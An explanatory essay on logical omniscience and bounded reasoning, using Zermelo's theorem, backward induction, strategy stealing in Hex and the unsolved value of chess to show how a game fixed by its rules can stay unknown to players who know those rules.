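# Logical omniscience and bounded minds: why a fully determined game can still be unpredictable to a weaker player

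## Games whose result is fixed by their rules

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. A logical consequence of some premises is a statement that must be true if the premises are true, so a logically omniscient student who learned the axioms of geometry would know all of its theorems at once. Real people and computers are bounded reasoners, with limited time, memory and methods, and have drawn only some of the consequences of what they know. The difference matters in epistemology, logic and probability theory, and board games are a simple example of it. The rules of chess determine who would win, or whether the game would be a draw, if both sides played perfectly, but none of the millions of people who know the rules knows which result it would be.

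### Strategies and game values

Chess, Go and tic-tac-toe are deterministic games of perfect information, meaning they have no chance moves and no hidden facts. In his lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson excludes backgammon and poker from this class because of the dice and the deal, battleship because of its hidden moves, and scissors-paper-rock because both players move at once. Shannon remarked in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), an early design for a chess program, that the only element of chance in chess is the choice of who plays white.

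*Game Theory*, a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, defines a strategy as a function that assigns a legal move to every situation in which the player might have to move, where a situation is the whole sequence of positions so far. A strategy for Black therefore includes replies to moves that no sensible opponent would make. One strategy for White and one for Black together determine an entire game, because White's strategy gives the first move, Black's gives the reply, and so on to the end. A winning strategy wins against every strategy the opponent could adopt, and a strategy that guarantees at least a draw wins or draws against every one.

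The game value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) that the position has when both sides play perfectly. In a 1913 paper on chess, which Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translate in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define this value without "subjective-psychological notions such as the 'perfect player'". His answer used only sets of legal continuations. White can force a win within a given number of moves exactly when there is a nonempty set of continuations that meets two conditions. Every continuation in the set ends in a White win within that number of moves, and wherever Black could have played a different move, the set also contains a continuation that starts the same way and then includes that move. Perfect play can then be defined from the value. In a game that must end, a player plays perfectly by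 never moving from a won position to a drawn or lost one, and never from a drawn position to a lost one.

### A pile of counters

Anyone can work out the values of positions in a small game by hand, using backward induction. This means starting at the end of the game and working out the value of each position from the values of the positions that can follow it. In one such game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has no draws, so every pile is either won or lost for the player to move.

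With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, that player must leave one, two or three, and the opponent takes the rest and wins. With five, six or seven, the player to move can win by leaving four. With eight, every legal move leaves five, six or seven, so the opponent can win.

| Counters in the pile | Value for the player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
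| 1 | Won | Take 1, the last counter |
| 2 | Won | Take 2, the last counters |
| 3 | Won | Take 3, the last counters |
| 4 | Lost | Every move leaves 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 | Won | Take 1, leaving 4 |
| 6 | Won | Take 2, leaving 4 |
| 7 | Won | Take 3, leaving 4 |
| 8 | Lost | Every move leaves 5, 6 or 7 |

The pattern repeats for piles of any size. The player to move loses against correct play if the pile is a multiple of four, and can force a win from any other pile. When your opponent faces a multiple of four and takes *k* counters, you can take 4 − *k*. Each round then removes four counters, so your opponent always faces a multiple of four and you take the last counter. Ferguson starts the game with 21 counters, where the first player can force a win only by taking one.

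The calculation used only the rules, but the answer is hard to see in them. If the players may take one, three or four counters instead, the lost piles become 2, 7, 9, 14, 16 and so on, the numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. Few people would guess that from the rules. Some experimental evidence suggests that even small games are hard to work out. In *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, Butler, Dufwenberg and Sundaram (2010) gave people a game of perfect information that was simple enough for them to compute optimal play, and most participants failed to do so at first.

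### What Zermelo's theorem guarantees

The same procedure works for chess, with a third label added for draws. The game forms a tree, with the starting position at the root and a branch for every legal move. The rules label the final positions. A position with White to move can be labelled once all its successors have labels. It is won for White if any successor is won for White, because White can move there. It is won for Black if every successor is won for Black. Otherwise it is a draw, because White can reach a drawn position but not a won one. The same steps apply with the colours exchanged when Black is to move. If the tree is finite, the labels eventually reach the root.

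By what textbooks call Zermelo's theorem, exactly one of three things is true of chess: White has a winning strategy, Black has one, or each side has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Maschler and colleagues list three properties of chess that the proof requires: the game is finite, it contains no chance, and each player knows all the earlier moves.

The theorem is stronger than the truism that every game of chess ends in a win or a draw. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Every round has a winner, but neither player has a winning strategy, because the opponent can beat either choice. This cannot happen when the players take turns and see every move. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the corresponding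 result for games without draws, such as the counter game: in every finite one, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

A second proof is shorter and shows more clearly why the theorem does not establish who wins. If White has a winning strategy, there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White such that, for every reply by Black, and so on to the end, White wins. Denying this claim means swapping "there is" and "for every" throughout, so that for every first move by White there is a reply by Black such that, for every second move by White, and so on, White does not win. These replies give Black a strategy that secures at least a draw whenever White has no winning strategy. By the same reasoning, if Black has no winning strategy, White can at least draw. If neither has one, both can secure a draw. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in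 *On Zermelo's theorem*, use this swap to prove a more general version for any two-player game with alternating moves and a fixed limit on its length.

The argument would still hold if knights moved like rooks, even though that change might well turn a drawn game into a won one. Because it applies equally to games won by White, games won by Black and drawn games, it cannot show which of these chess is. The labelling proof does give a method for finding out, but it requires searching the whole game tree, which is far too large in chess. Shannon therefore described the theorem as being, for practical purposes, "of the nature of an existence theorem". Zermelo wrote in 1913 that the result from the starting position was still an open question, and it remains one. Shannon leaned towards a draw, based on games between masters (he cites a world championship match in which 25 of the 34 games were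 drawn). That is a reasonable guess from experience, but the theorem does not imply it.

Sometimes a clever argument can narrow down a game's result without any search. Shannon considered chess with an extra rule that lets players pass. In this game White can at least draw. If White has a winning first move, he plays it. Otherwise he passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either.

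A similar argument gives a stronger result for Chomp, a game Ferguson sets as an exercise. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything above it and to its right, and whoever takes the bottom-left square loses. The first player can win on any board with more than one square. Suppose the first player removes only the top-right corner. If that move wins, the claim holds. If it does not, the second player has a winning reply, but that reply would have removed the corner as well, so the first player could have opened with it. The proof establishes the game's value without identifying a winning move, so someone who knows the value may not know how to achieve it.

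Textbooks disagree about whom to credit for this result, and Maschler and colleagues name John von Neumann. Schwalbe and Walker point out that Zermelo spent most of his paper on a different problem, how many moves a forced win can take, and that he did not use backward induction. The first proof by that method seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Schwalbe and Walker credit the clear general statement to the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, writing in 1928–29.

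Amir and Evstigneev assume that a threefold repetition ends the game automatically, which makes the game finite. Under the rules that Maschler and colleagues give, the player to move has to request the draw, so a game could go on forever if neither player did. The theorem still holds if an endless game counts as a draw, as it did for Zermelo.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether the result of a chess game is determined may mean the game value, a game between two computer programs, or a game between two people. The answers differ because different things determine the result in each case.

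The rules alone fix a game's value. The value is defined over every strategy that either side could adopt, so it is the same whoever plays.

The actual result is how a particular game between two particular players ends. If both players are fixed programs that use no random numbers, each always makes the same move in the same situation, so each amounts to a strategy. A pair of strategies determines a whole game, so the rules and the programs together fix the actual result before the first move. This result can differ from the game value. For example, a pile of six counters is a win for the player to move, who should take two. But if both programs always remove one counter, the second player takes the last one and wins. The first program gives up a winning position at six and again at two, and the second gives one up at three, where it could have taken all the remaining counters. If the first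 program instead follows the rule of four, the first player wins, although the value of the starting pile is the same in both games.

A program counts as fixed only if nothing outside the program and the game affects its moves. Shannon recommended adding a random element, because an opponent who had beaten an unvarying machine once could win every time by repeating the same moves. A time limit can have a similar effect, because a program that searches until time runs out may choose a different move depending on how fast the processor is running.

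When two people play chess, the result can depend on many physical facts. A player may be tired, misread the clock, or accept a draw in a winning position because a draw is enough to win the tournament. The laws of physics may fix all of this too, but they would do so through the state of the players' brains and the room, which the rules of chess don't describe. A spectator who doesn't know how such a game will end is uncertain in the ordinary way, because they lack many of these facts.

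We can exclude such facts by imagining a logical game, as Yudkowsky calls it in *Logical game*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. In real chess, a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the board when he is not looking. In logical chess, the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are its only laws of physics. This removes the ordinary reasons a human game is hard to predict, but it doesn't change the game value. It also doesn't change the result between two fixed programs, provided the programs are part of the description.

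A player of unlimited intellect would have no uncertainty about the result of a game whose result is fixed by its rules. Shannon imagined two such players, Mr. A and Mr. B, sitting down to chess. They draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one of them resigns or one offers a draw and the other accepts. Actual players see the same pieces and know the same rules, but they have to play the game to find out how it ends. Programmers are in much the same position with their own programs. Shannon noted that the designer of a chess program, having written its instructions, could in principle calculate its move in any position, but that in practice the calculation would take far too long.

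The rules of chess determine the value of the starting position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly, but neither a beginner nor the world champion knows what it is. Neither lacks any information about the game, since the position is in full view and the rules are complete. A poker player deciding whether to call a bet, by contrast, doesn't know her opponent's cards, and seeing them would tell her whether she had won. If knowing some premises meant knowing everything that follows from them, every beginner would know the value of the starting position as soon as they learned the rules.

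## Logical omniscience: the assumption that a knower knows every consequence

The most widely used logic of knowledge implies that a knower knows every logical consequence of what they know. It goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained knowledge in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things might be for all a person knows.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

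Hintikka's basic assumption, in a 1969 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, was that an attitude such as knowledge divides possible worlds into those compatible with it and those incompatible with it. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. The yard might contain a hen that clucks all the time, a dog that never barks, both, or neither, which makes four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, which leaves the two worlds with a hen. She knows there is a hen because both of these worlds contain one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog, because only one of them does.

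Here KA means "the agent knows that A", and "A implies B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. Two principles follow from Hintikka's definition.

1. K(A implies B) implies (KA implies KB). If "A implies B" and A are both true in every compatible world, then B is true in every one of them too.
2. If A is a theorem of logic, then KA. A theorem is true in every possible world, so it is true in the compatible ones.

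Neither principle mentions time, memory or effort. Together they make the agent logically omniscient, and the case of chess shows how.

### Why the model's chess player knows who wins

Take the version of chess in which repetition ends the game automatically, so that the game tree is finite. Let R be a complete statement of the rules. Let V be whichever of these three statements is true: White has a winning strategy, Black has one, or each side can guarantee at least a draw.

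1. "R implies V" is a theorem. Backward induction would prove V from R, and the proof would be finite, although far too long for anyone to write out.
2. By the second principle, the agent knows this theorem: K(R implies V).
3. By the first principle, K(R implies V) implies (KR implies KV).
4. The agent knows the rules, so KR. Therefore KV, and the agent knows the game value of chess.

The argument applies equally to a grandmaster and to a child who has just learned the moves. It proves that the agent knows the value but doesn't show what the value is.

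Anyone who has followed the proof of Zermelo's theorem knows that one of the three statements is true, but the derivation implies that the agent also knows which one.

The model cannot describe a chess player's ignorance of the game's value. It represents Zoe's ignorance about the dog as two remaining worlds in which the facts about the dog differ. For a player who knows the rules of chess, it would need one remaining world in which chess is a draw and another in which it is a win for White. But only one of these is logically possible, given the rules. Chess therefore has the same value in all the player's remaining worlds, and by Hintikka's definition she knows that value.

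Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, use chess to illustrate why logical omniscience is unrealistic. They also give an example they credit to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which a logically omniscient agent who knows the product of two primes would also know both primes.

*Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI International, opens with two computer agents that are about to play chess and apply the derivation to themselves. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second says yes. The first argues that the second must then know whether White can force a win from the start. After some thought, the second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. Both programs are state of the art, but neither could search enough of the game tree to find the answer. The paper attributes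 their mistake to a faulty model of belief, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

Shannon's Mr. A and Mr. B also stopped before the first move, but they knew whether to resign or offer a draw. The two programs have only an argument that they know who would win. If one had asked the other for the result, the other could not have answered.

### Several assumptions under one name

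Philosophers use "logical omniscience" for a family of assumptions. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, and the table gives the six most relevant here.

| Assumption | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of all valid statements | The agent knows every logical truth | A logical truth too long for anyone to read |
| Closure under entailment | If A entails B, anyone who knows A knows B | From the rules of chess to its value |
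| Closure under equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent, anyone who knows A knows B | From one theorem to a differently worded equivalent |
| Closure under known implication | Anyone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B | From "this pile is a multiple of four" and "if it is a multiple of four, I am lost" to "I am lost" |
| Closure under conjunction | Anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B | From "the king and the rook are on their first squares" to "the king is on its first square" |
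| Closure under disjunction | Anyone who knows A knows "A or B", for any B | From "birds fly" to "birds fly or the moon is cheese" |

The derivation for chess used the first and fourth of these. Together they give closure under entailment, because an agent who knows every logical truth knows every valid implication, and can then apply it to whatever else she knows. Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest assumption of all, since it yields the others. (This holds if the agent may combine premises that she knows separately.)

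Some of the assumptions are much more plausible than others. It is hard to imagine someone who knows that the king and the rook are both on their first squares but doesn't know that the king is. Closure under equivalence is less plausible, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts a well-known counterexample to it from the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France. The statement "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to the same statement with "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" added, because the addition is a logical truth. But William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew the longer statement.

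William couldn't have understood the question, so no amount of calculation would have helped him. A chess beginner who wonders whether White can force a win does understand the question, but doesn't know the answer; that is the only thing the beginner lacks.

### Easy steps and long chains

The quickest way to get rid of omniscience is to drop all of these assumptions, but then the agent can't reason at all. She might know that it is her turn with three counters left, and that whoever moves with three left can win by taking them, and still not know that she can win. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, describes this result for models that add impossible worlds, in which the truths of logic can be false. If anything may happen in such worlds, it is easy to model agents who can't make even the most elementary deductions, but much harder to model an agent who can reason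 without being omniscient. Artemov and Kuznets similarly object that avoiding omniscience by denying agents some or all of their deductive abilities leaves only a trivial logic of knowledge.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that assuming only that a knower always makes the easy inferences still leads to full logical omniscience. An example of an easy inference is concluding B from A and the fact that A implies B. First-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") has systems of deduction in which each step is simple and a sequence of such steps reaches every logical consequence. If an agent's knowledge always includes whatever is one simple step away, it also includes the result of two steps, then three, and so on to the end of any proof.

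Games illustrate the problem well because it follows from assuming that a player always makes one easy kind of inference. Suppose that whenever she knows the values of all the positions that can follow a given position, she also knows the value of that position. This seems reasonable, since she only has to check whether one of the moves leads to a win. She knows the values of the final positions from the rules, so by backward induction she knows the value of every position, including the first. This takes only 21 steps in the counter game with 21 counters and would take an astronomical number in chess, but the assumption places no limit on the number of steps.

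The argument assumes that if a step is easy, the agent has already taken it. Most people can work out the value of a position if someone tells them the values of its successors, but they may not have done this for every position whose successors' values they know. Someone who takes one step a second has taken only sixty after a minute and still has the rest of the proof to do. It is plausible that a competent reasoner can take any one easy step, given a little time and a reason to bother, but closure requires that she has already taken them all.

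*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) accounts for this difference by giving each agent an initial set of beliefs and a process of deduction that derives some of their consequences, but not necessarily all. The model therefore has to include details about the agent's methods, which Hintikka's definition did not need.

### Certainty about every logical truth

The standard theory doesn't allow us to describe the chess player's ignorance with probabilities instead, for example by saying that she is 70% confident of a draw. Probabilism is the view that a person's degrees of confidence are rational only if they obey the axioms of probability. Dogramaci lists three axioms. Every logical truth has probability 1, no statement has a negative probability, and if two statements logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.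 It follows that a logical consequence is always at least as probable as the statement that entails it.

A player who is certain of the rules of chess gives R probability 1. V follows from R, so she must also give V probability 1 and the other two possible values probability 0. If chess is a draw, she must be certain that it is, and if White can force a win, the player must give a draw probability 0. Being 70% confident in a draw violates the axioms in either case, so Shannon's cautious leaning towards a draw would count as irrational whatever the true value of chess is.

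The same goes for mathematics. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. Doubt was reasonable even after Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in public, because that proof contained an error. The axioms also require equal confidence in logically equivalent statements, even if nobody has shown that they are equivalent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that standard Bayesianism, the theory of rational belief based on these axioms, assumes that an agent has instant access to everything. He would like a more realistic model that makes no assumptions about how the agent's mind works, such as whether it stores information as sentences, but he isn't sure one is possible.

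### What kind of idealization?

Nobody thinks real people are logically omniscient, so defenders of these theories call the assumption an idealization. In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Stalnaker asked what kind of idealization this is supposed to be. He found it especially puzzling because an agent who already knows every consequence has no use for computation. A logically omniscient chess player, for example, would not need a chess program or have to think about her next move.

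One answer is that omniscience is a simplification like those scientists often use. Physicists ignore friction, and a standard model in ecology treats the number of animals in a population as a continuous quantity. Yap's *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* defends epistemic logic this way, as a descriptive model comparable to the idealized models of science. This seems right for Zoe, because her problem is that she can't see the yard, and the little reasoning she has to do hardly matters. But two chess players who know the same rules differ in little except how much they have worked out, so a model that ignores reasoning ignores almost everything that distinguishes them. Dogramaci adds that even if a simplification makes a theorist's work easier, that is no reason to believe its absurd results.

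Others take the logic to describe implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what a person knows, whether or not she has ever thought of it. On this reading, the beginner implicitly knows the value of chess and only needs to make it explicit. Jago accepts that the logic can be read this way but notes an objection by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, that we would still lack a logic of explicit knowledge, which is what a player uses at the board. Saying that the beginner "implicitly knows" the value also adds little to saying that it follows from the rules.

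In his 1962 defence, Hintikka tried to connect implicit knowledge with what a person could come to accept. If someone can show a man, by an argument he would accept, that *q* follows from what he knows, it would be irrational for him to persist in saying that he doesn't know whether *q* is true. Hintikka called such a statement indefensible. He took his logic to show which statements about knowledge are indefensible, and accepted that people often don't know what follows from what they know.

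Critics attacked this almost at once. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that it is not indefensible to say a person has missed a consequence of what he knows, since this may well be true, and that any fault lies in the person's neglect. Jago argues that Hintikka's test also fails to match Hintikka's logic. Almost anyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this doesn't count as known in the logic because it is not a truth of logic. Conversely, some statements are so long that no physical being could follow an argument for them, yet they count as known if they are valid.

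Chess falls under this second objection. When a beginner says that she knows the rules but not the game's value, nobody can correct her by argument, because a complete labelling of the game tree is too long for her to follow. Her statement is therefore defensible by Hintikka's test, but in his logic it is a contradiction. One could repair the test by requiring only that a proof exist, whether or not anyone could follow it. Jago replies that this makes the defence trivial, because it explains why the agent must know *q* by repeating that *q* follows.

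### Omniscience as an ideal of rationality

The most ambitious defence treats omniscience as a standard that real people fail to meet. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Smithies argues that a perfectly rational person would be certain of every logical truth. He draws on the philosopher David Christensen, who defended a similar view in 2004.

Such a view has to explain why rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about everything else. The philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact is just as much an ideal as knowing every logical one, yet nobody thinks that ignorance of an empirical fact is always a failure of rationality. Christensen answers with an example. Kelly and Cherry both know that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger. Kelly also knows that she is near one, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry doesn't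 believe that Kelly is in danger either, but only because she doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Kelly has made a serious reasoning error, while Cherry merely lacks information. Christensen concludes that removing every mistake like Kelly's would, in the limit, result in logical omniscience.

Smithies answers the objection that nobody can meet this standard by arguing that people can be irrational without being able to help it. As Christensen puts it, "we need not grade on effort". Patients with Capgras delusion, for example, believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and they can't reason their way out of the belief, but it is still irrational. We also rank people by standards that nobody reaches, for instance in chess and in morality.

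Smithies distinguishes the ideal standard from ordinary ones that take human limits into account, and he doesn't claim that we should blame people for falling short of the ideal. By ordinary standards, someone who has checked a complicated proof several times still shouldn't bet a house against a nickel that it is correct, though an ideally rational person would. Given a list of fifty theorems and fifty false statements, all so complicated that you can only guess which is which, you should be 50% confident in each. A chess player who is unsure of the game's value is also reasonable by these standards.

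Dogramaci accepts the verdict on Kelly but denies that it applies to every consequence. His explanation comes from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that a good reasoner avoids cluttering her mind with pointless conclusions. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the conclusion follows in one simple step. Dogramaci therefore proposes that rationality requires a person to hold a belief only if it is a simple or recognized consequence of what she knows and she is, or ought to be, interested in the matter.

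Dogramaci also distinguishes two senses of "ideal". In Smithies's sense, an ideally rational person always follows every norm of rationality. A reasoner with unlimited speed and memory is ideal in a different sense, and Dogramaci sees no reason why someone who is ideal in the first sense should also be ideal in the second. "Calculate faster!" might be good advice for someone who wants to be a fast calculator, but he denies that it is a norm of rationality. He replies similarly to a popular argument that anyone who breaks the axioms of probability has less accurate beliefs than someone who obeys them. Before anyone proved Fermat's theorem, certainty that it was true would have been accurate but not rational.

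Christensen compared ideal rationality to ideal chess. Garry Kasparov was a superb player who didn't play perfectly, and we easily understand the standard he fell short of. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a believer can often decline to form an opinion. The reply works well for trivia, but it doesn't help much with the value of chess itself, which interests many players. A player deciding whether to accept a draw also has to act on some view of the position.

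Dogramaci's proposal still excuses these players, because the value of chess is not one simple step from anything they know. The chain of easy steps could return, however, if being interested in a conclusion meant being interested in every step toward it. A player who cares about the starting position would then have to care about the positions that follow it, and so on to the end of the game, drawing each simple conclusion in turn. But nobody can attend to so many positions, and Dogramaci can build this limit into what rationality requires because he treats interest and attention as the same thing. Smithies could answer that the limit excuses the player without changing the standard.

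The underlying disagreement is about what a logical fact does for someone who hasn't discovered it. Smithies thinks logical truths themselves justify belief in them. If chess is a draw, everyone who knows the rules already has justification for being certain of it but lacks the reasoning needed to use that justification. He also holds that rationality requires us to believe whatever we have sufficient justification to believe. Dogramaci denies this second claim. He says that even if the justification exists, it permits us to believe but doesn't oblige us to.

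## Consequences not yet computed, and the cost of reaching them

Smithies and Dogramaci disagree about what a chess player ought to believe, but both accept that she knows the rules and has worked out only some of what follows from them. Two sets of statements are enough to describe her situation exactly. Let Cn(R) be the set of all logical consequences of the rules R. Let D(*a*, *t*) be the set of those that agent *a* has derived by time *t*, meaning that she has completed a proof or calculation that ends in them. Her uncomputed consequences are whatever is in the first set but not in the second:

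U(*a*, *t*) = Cn(R) − D(*a*, *t*)

The rules alone determine their consequences, Cn(R), but the set an agent has derived, D, depends on the agent. The value of chess, its result under perfect play, is in Cn(R), but no person or computer has derived it yet, so it is in U for all of them. Having an opinion about a statement, as Shannon had about the value of chess, does not move it from U to D.

U never runs out, because any set of rules has infinitely many consequences, most of them trivial. Computing a consequence still removes it from U, and forgetting it puts it back. The values of positions, however, form a finite list that a player can finish. In the game with 21 counters, someone who has worked out the piles up to four has 17 values left to compute, and someone who has proved the rule of four has none.

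Two players who know the same rules will usually have left different consequences uncomputed, and each may have worked out some that the other hasn't. One may have studied rook endings and the other openings. To say that one of them has computed more, we have to specify which consequences matter to the game they are playing.

The difficulty of computing a consequence is a poor guide to its importance. If Black is threatening mate next move, White needs to know it and can calculate it in seconds. But *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* describes a computer search that found a position in which the winning side needs 243 moves, and hardly any real game will reach that position.

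### How large the games are

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to compute in full. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so the grid has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible arrangements, of which 5,478 can arise in play. If each game stops as soon as someone has three in a row, there are 255,168 possible games. A computer can go through them all in about a second. A patient person can do this by hand, because symmetry reduces the nine opening moves to three: a corner, an edge or the centre.

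Shannon assumed that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ games. He estimated the number of positions at about 10⁴³, using a formula that leaves all 32 pieces on the board. A later estimate of the number of legal positions is about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. There are far more games than positions because many games pass through the same position. Backward induction needs to label each position only once, so the number of positions is the more relevant figure, though it is still hopelessly large.

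These numbers don't prove that chess is hard. Fraenkel (2006) rejects the common explanation that chess is difficult because it has so many possible moves. His counterexample is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is very easy. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses against best play exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. Fifty piles of up to nine counters have 10⁵⁰ positions, more than chess, and a schoolchild could work out who wins from any of them in a few minutes.

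A game can also be easy to solve even when it can be played out in a huge number of ways. A single pile of 500 counters allows about 10¹³² different games, more than Shannon's figure for chess, yet a player who knows the rule of four can solve it immediately.

### What the theorem about large boards proves

Chess might therefore have an easy strategy that nobody has noticed. Fraenkel thinks this unlikely, mainly because of a theorem that he and David Lichtenstein published in 1981. They proved that, for chess on an *n* × *n* board, deciding whether White can force a win from any given position is Exptime-complete.

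A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The class Exptime also includes problems that need exponentially many steps, with an exponent that grows as a power of *n*. A problem in Exptime is Exptime-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Some problems in Exptime provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no Exptime-complete problem has one, including chess on growing boards. The proof for chess constructs enormous positions in which rooks act as switches and queens run along corridors between walls of pawns. White can win such a position exactly when the first player can win a certain game of logic that takes exponential time to solve.

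The theorem concerns how quickly the required computation grows with board size, so it doesn't establish how much is needed on the ordinary board, where *n* is always 8. If three tiny programs print "White wins", "Black wins" and "draw", one of them gives the correct value of the starting position almost instantly, but we don't know which one. The ordinary board also has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the value of every one. The theorem also concerns the hardest positions on each board, and the usual starting position may be much easier than those.

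Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A rule like this limits the length of the game, and nobody has proved that the game with such a limit needs exponential time.

The theorem is still some evidence about real chess. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* takes it as prima facie evidence that chess will always have "a large, hard core of tactics that resists simple analysis". This seems reasonable, because a simple theory of chess that worked on boards of every size would contradict the theorem. Any simple theory of ordinary chess would therefore have to exploit something special about the 8 × 8 board.

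### Solving games by search and by argument

In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced that checkers, also called English draughts, is a draw with perfect play. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team's computers had worked on it, with interruptions, since 1989. The computers searched forward from the starting position until they reached endings whose values they had already computed by working backwards.

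Othello took longer to solve. *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper about an Othello program, noted that nobody knew a perfect strategy for the game, although the best programs could already search it to the end with 20 to 30 moves left. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computer proof that Othello is also a draw. By his figures, it has about 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games.

A search can be much smaller than the game because it can skip most of the lines. Takizawa used a standard technique called alpha-beta search. Suppose White has found a move that secures a draw and is now considering another. If the first reply she examines wins for Black, she can reject the move without looking at Black's other replies. When the search tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the total number of lines. For chess, the square root of Shannon's figure is still 10⁶⁰.

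By contrast, the winner of Hex under perfect play can be determined without any search. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, usually 11 by 11, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with a chain of stones. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws, and one of the players must have a winning strategy. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player has one, using an argument now called strategy stealing.

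1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player could place a stone anywhere and from then on pretend to be the second player, following that strategy.
3. If the strategy ever told her to play where she already had a stone, she could play anywhere else instead. An extra stone never hurts in Hex.
4. She would then win, so both players would have winning strategies, which is impossible.

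The first player therefore has a winning strategy but, as in Chomp, the proof does not show what it is. The same argument fails in chess because an extra move can hurt, as in positions that are lost only because the player has to move.

| Game | Positions | Value of the starting position | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Draw | Complete search, possible by hand |
| Checkers | About 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Search from 1989 to 2007 |
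| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Draw | Search, announced by Takizawa |
| Chess | About 10⁴³ (Shannon) | Unknown | |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Fewer than 10⁵⁸ | First player wins | Strategy stealing, without search |

Hex is the largest game in the table, yet only tic-tac-toe's value takes less work to prove. But a player who has read Nash's proof can still lose as first player to someone who has not, because the proof establishes only that the first player can win. She would still have to compute the winning moves from the rules.

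### How much of chess is solved

As of 2026, nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but endgame tables give the value of every position with only a few pieces left. Programs build these tables by backward induction from the checkmates.

The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, are free to use and complete except for positions in which castling is still possible. A reader's comment on Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the number of positions as 423,836,835,667,331. In February 2026 Lichess released tables for some eight-piece endings, computed with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky. Lichess' *Op1* describes them as covering a large share of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. They take up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 trillion bytes.

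According to Kryukov (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, the largest single eight-piece ending has 87,076,702,767,652 legal positions, about a fifth of the total for all the seven-piece tables. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated in May that computing White's wins in all the eight-piece endings would take about three years with 150 large hard disks. Another developer in the thread thought Koistinen's average of five hours per ending was far too optimistic, but also thought he had counted too many endings. These are forum estimates and not very reliable, but both developers were discussing how to compute a set of tables that did not yet exist.

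Chess starts with 32 pieces. Solving it the way Schaeffer's team solved checkers would require a forward search from the starting position to the endgame tables, along every line of play the search could not skip. Extending the tables from seven pieces to eight would shorten that search only slightly.

### Finding a win and checking one

Chess problems often ask for a mate in two, in which White moves, Black replies and White gives checkmate. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to consider. A solver may need an evening to find the solution, but a friend can check it in five minutes by confirming that it answers each of Black's roughly 30 replies with checkmate.

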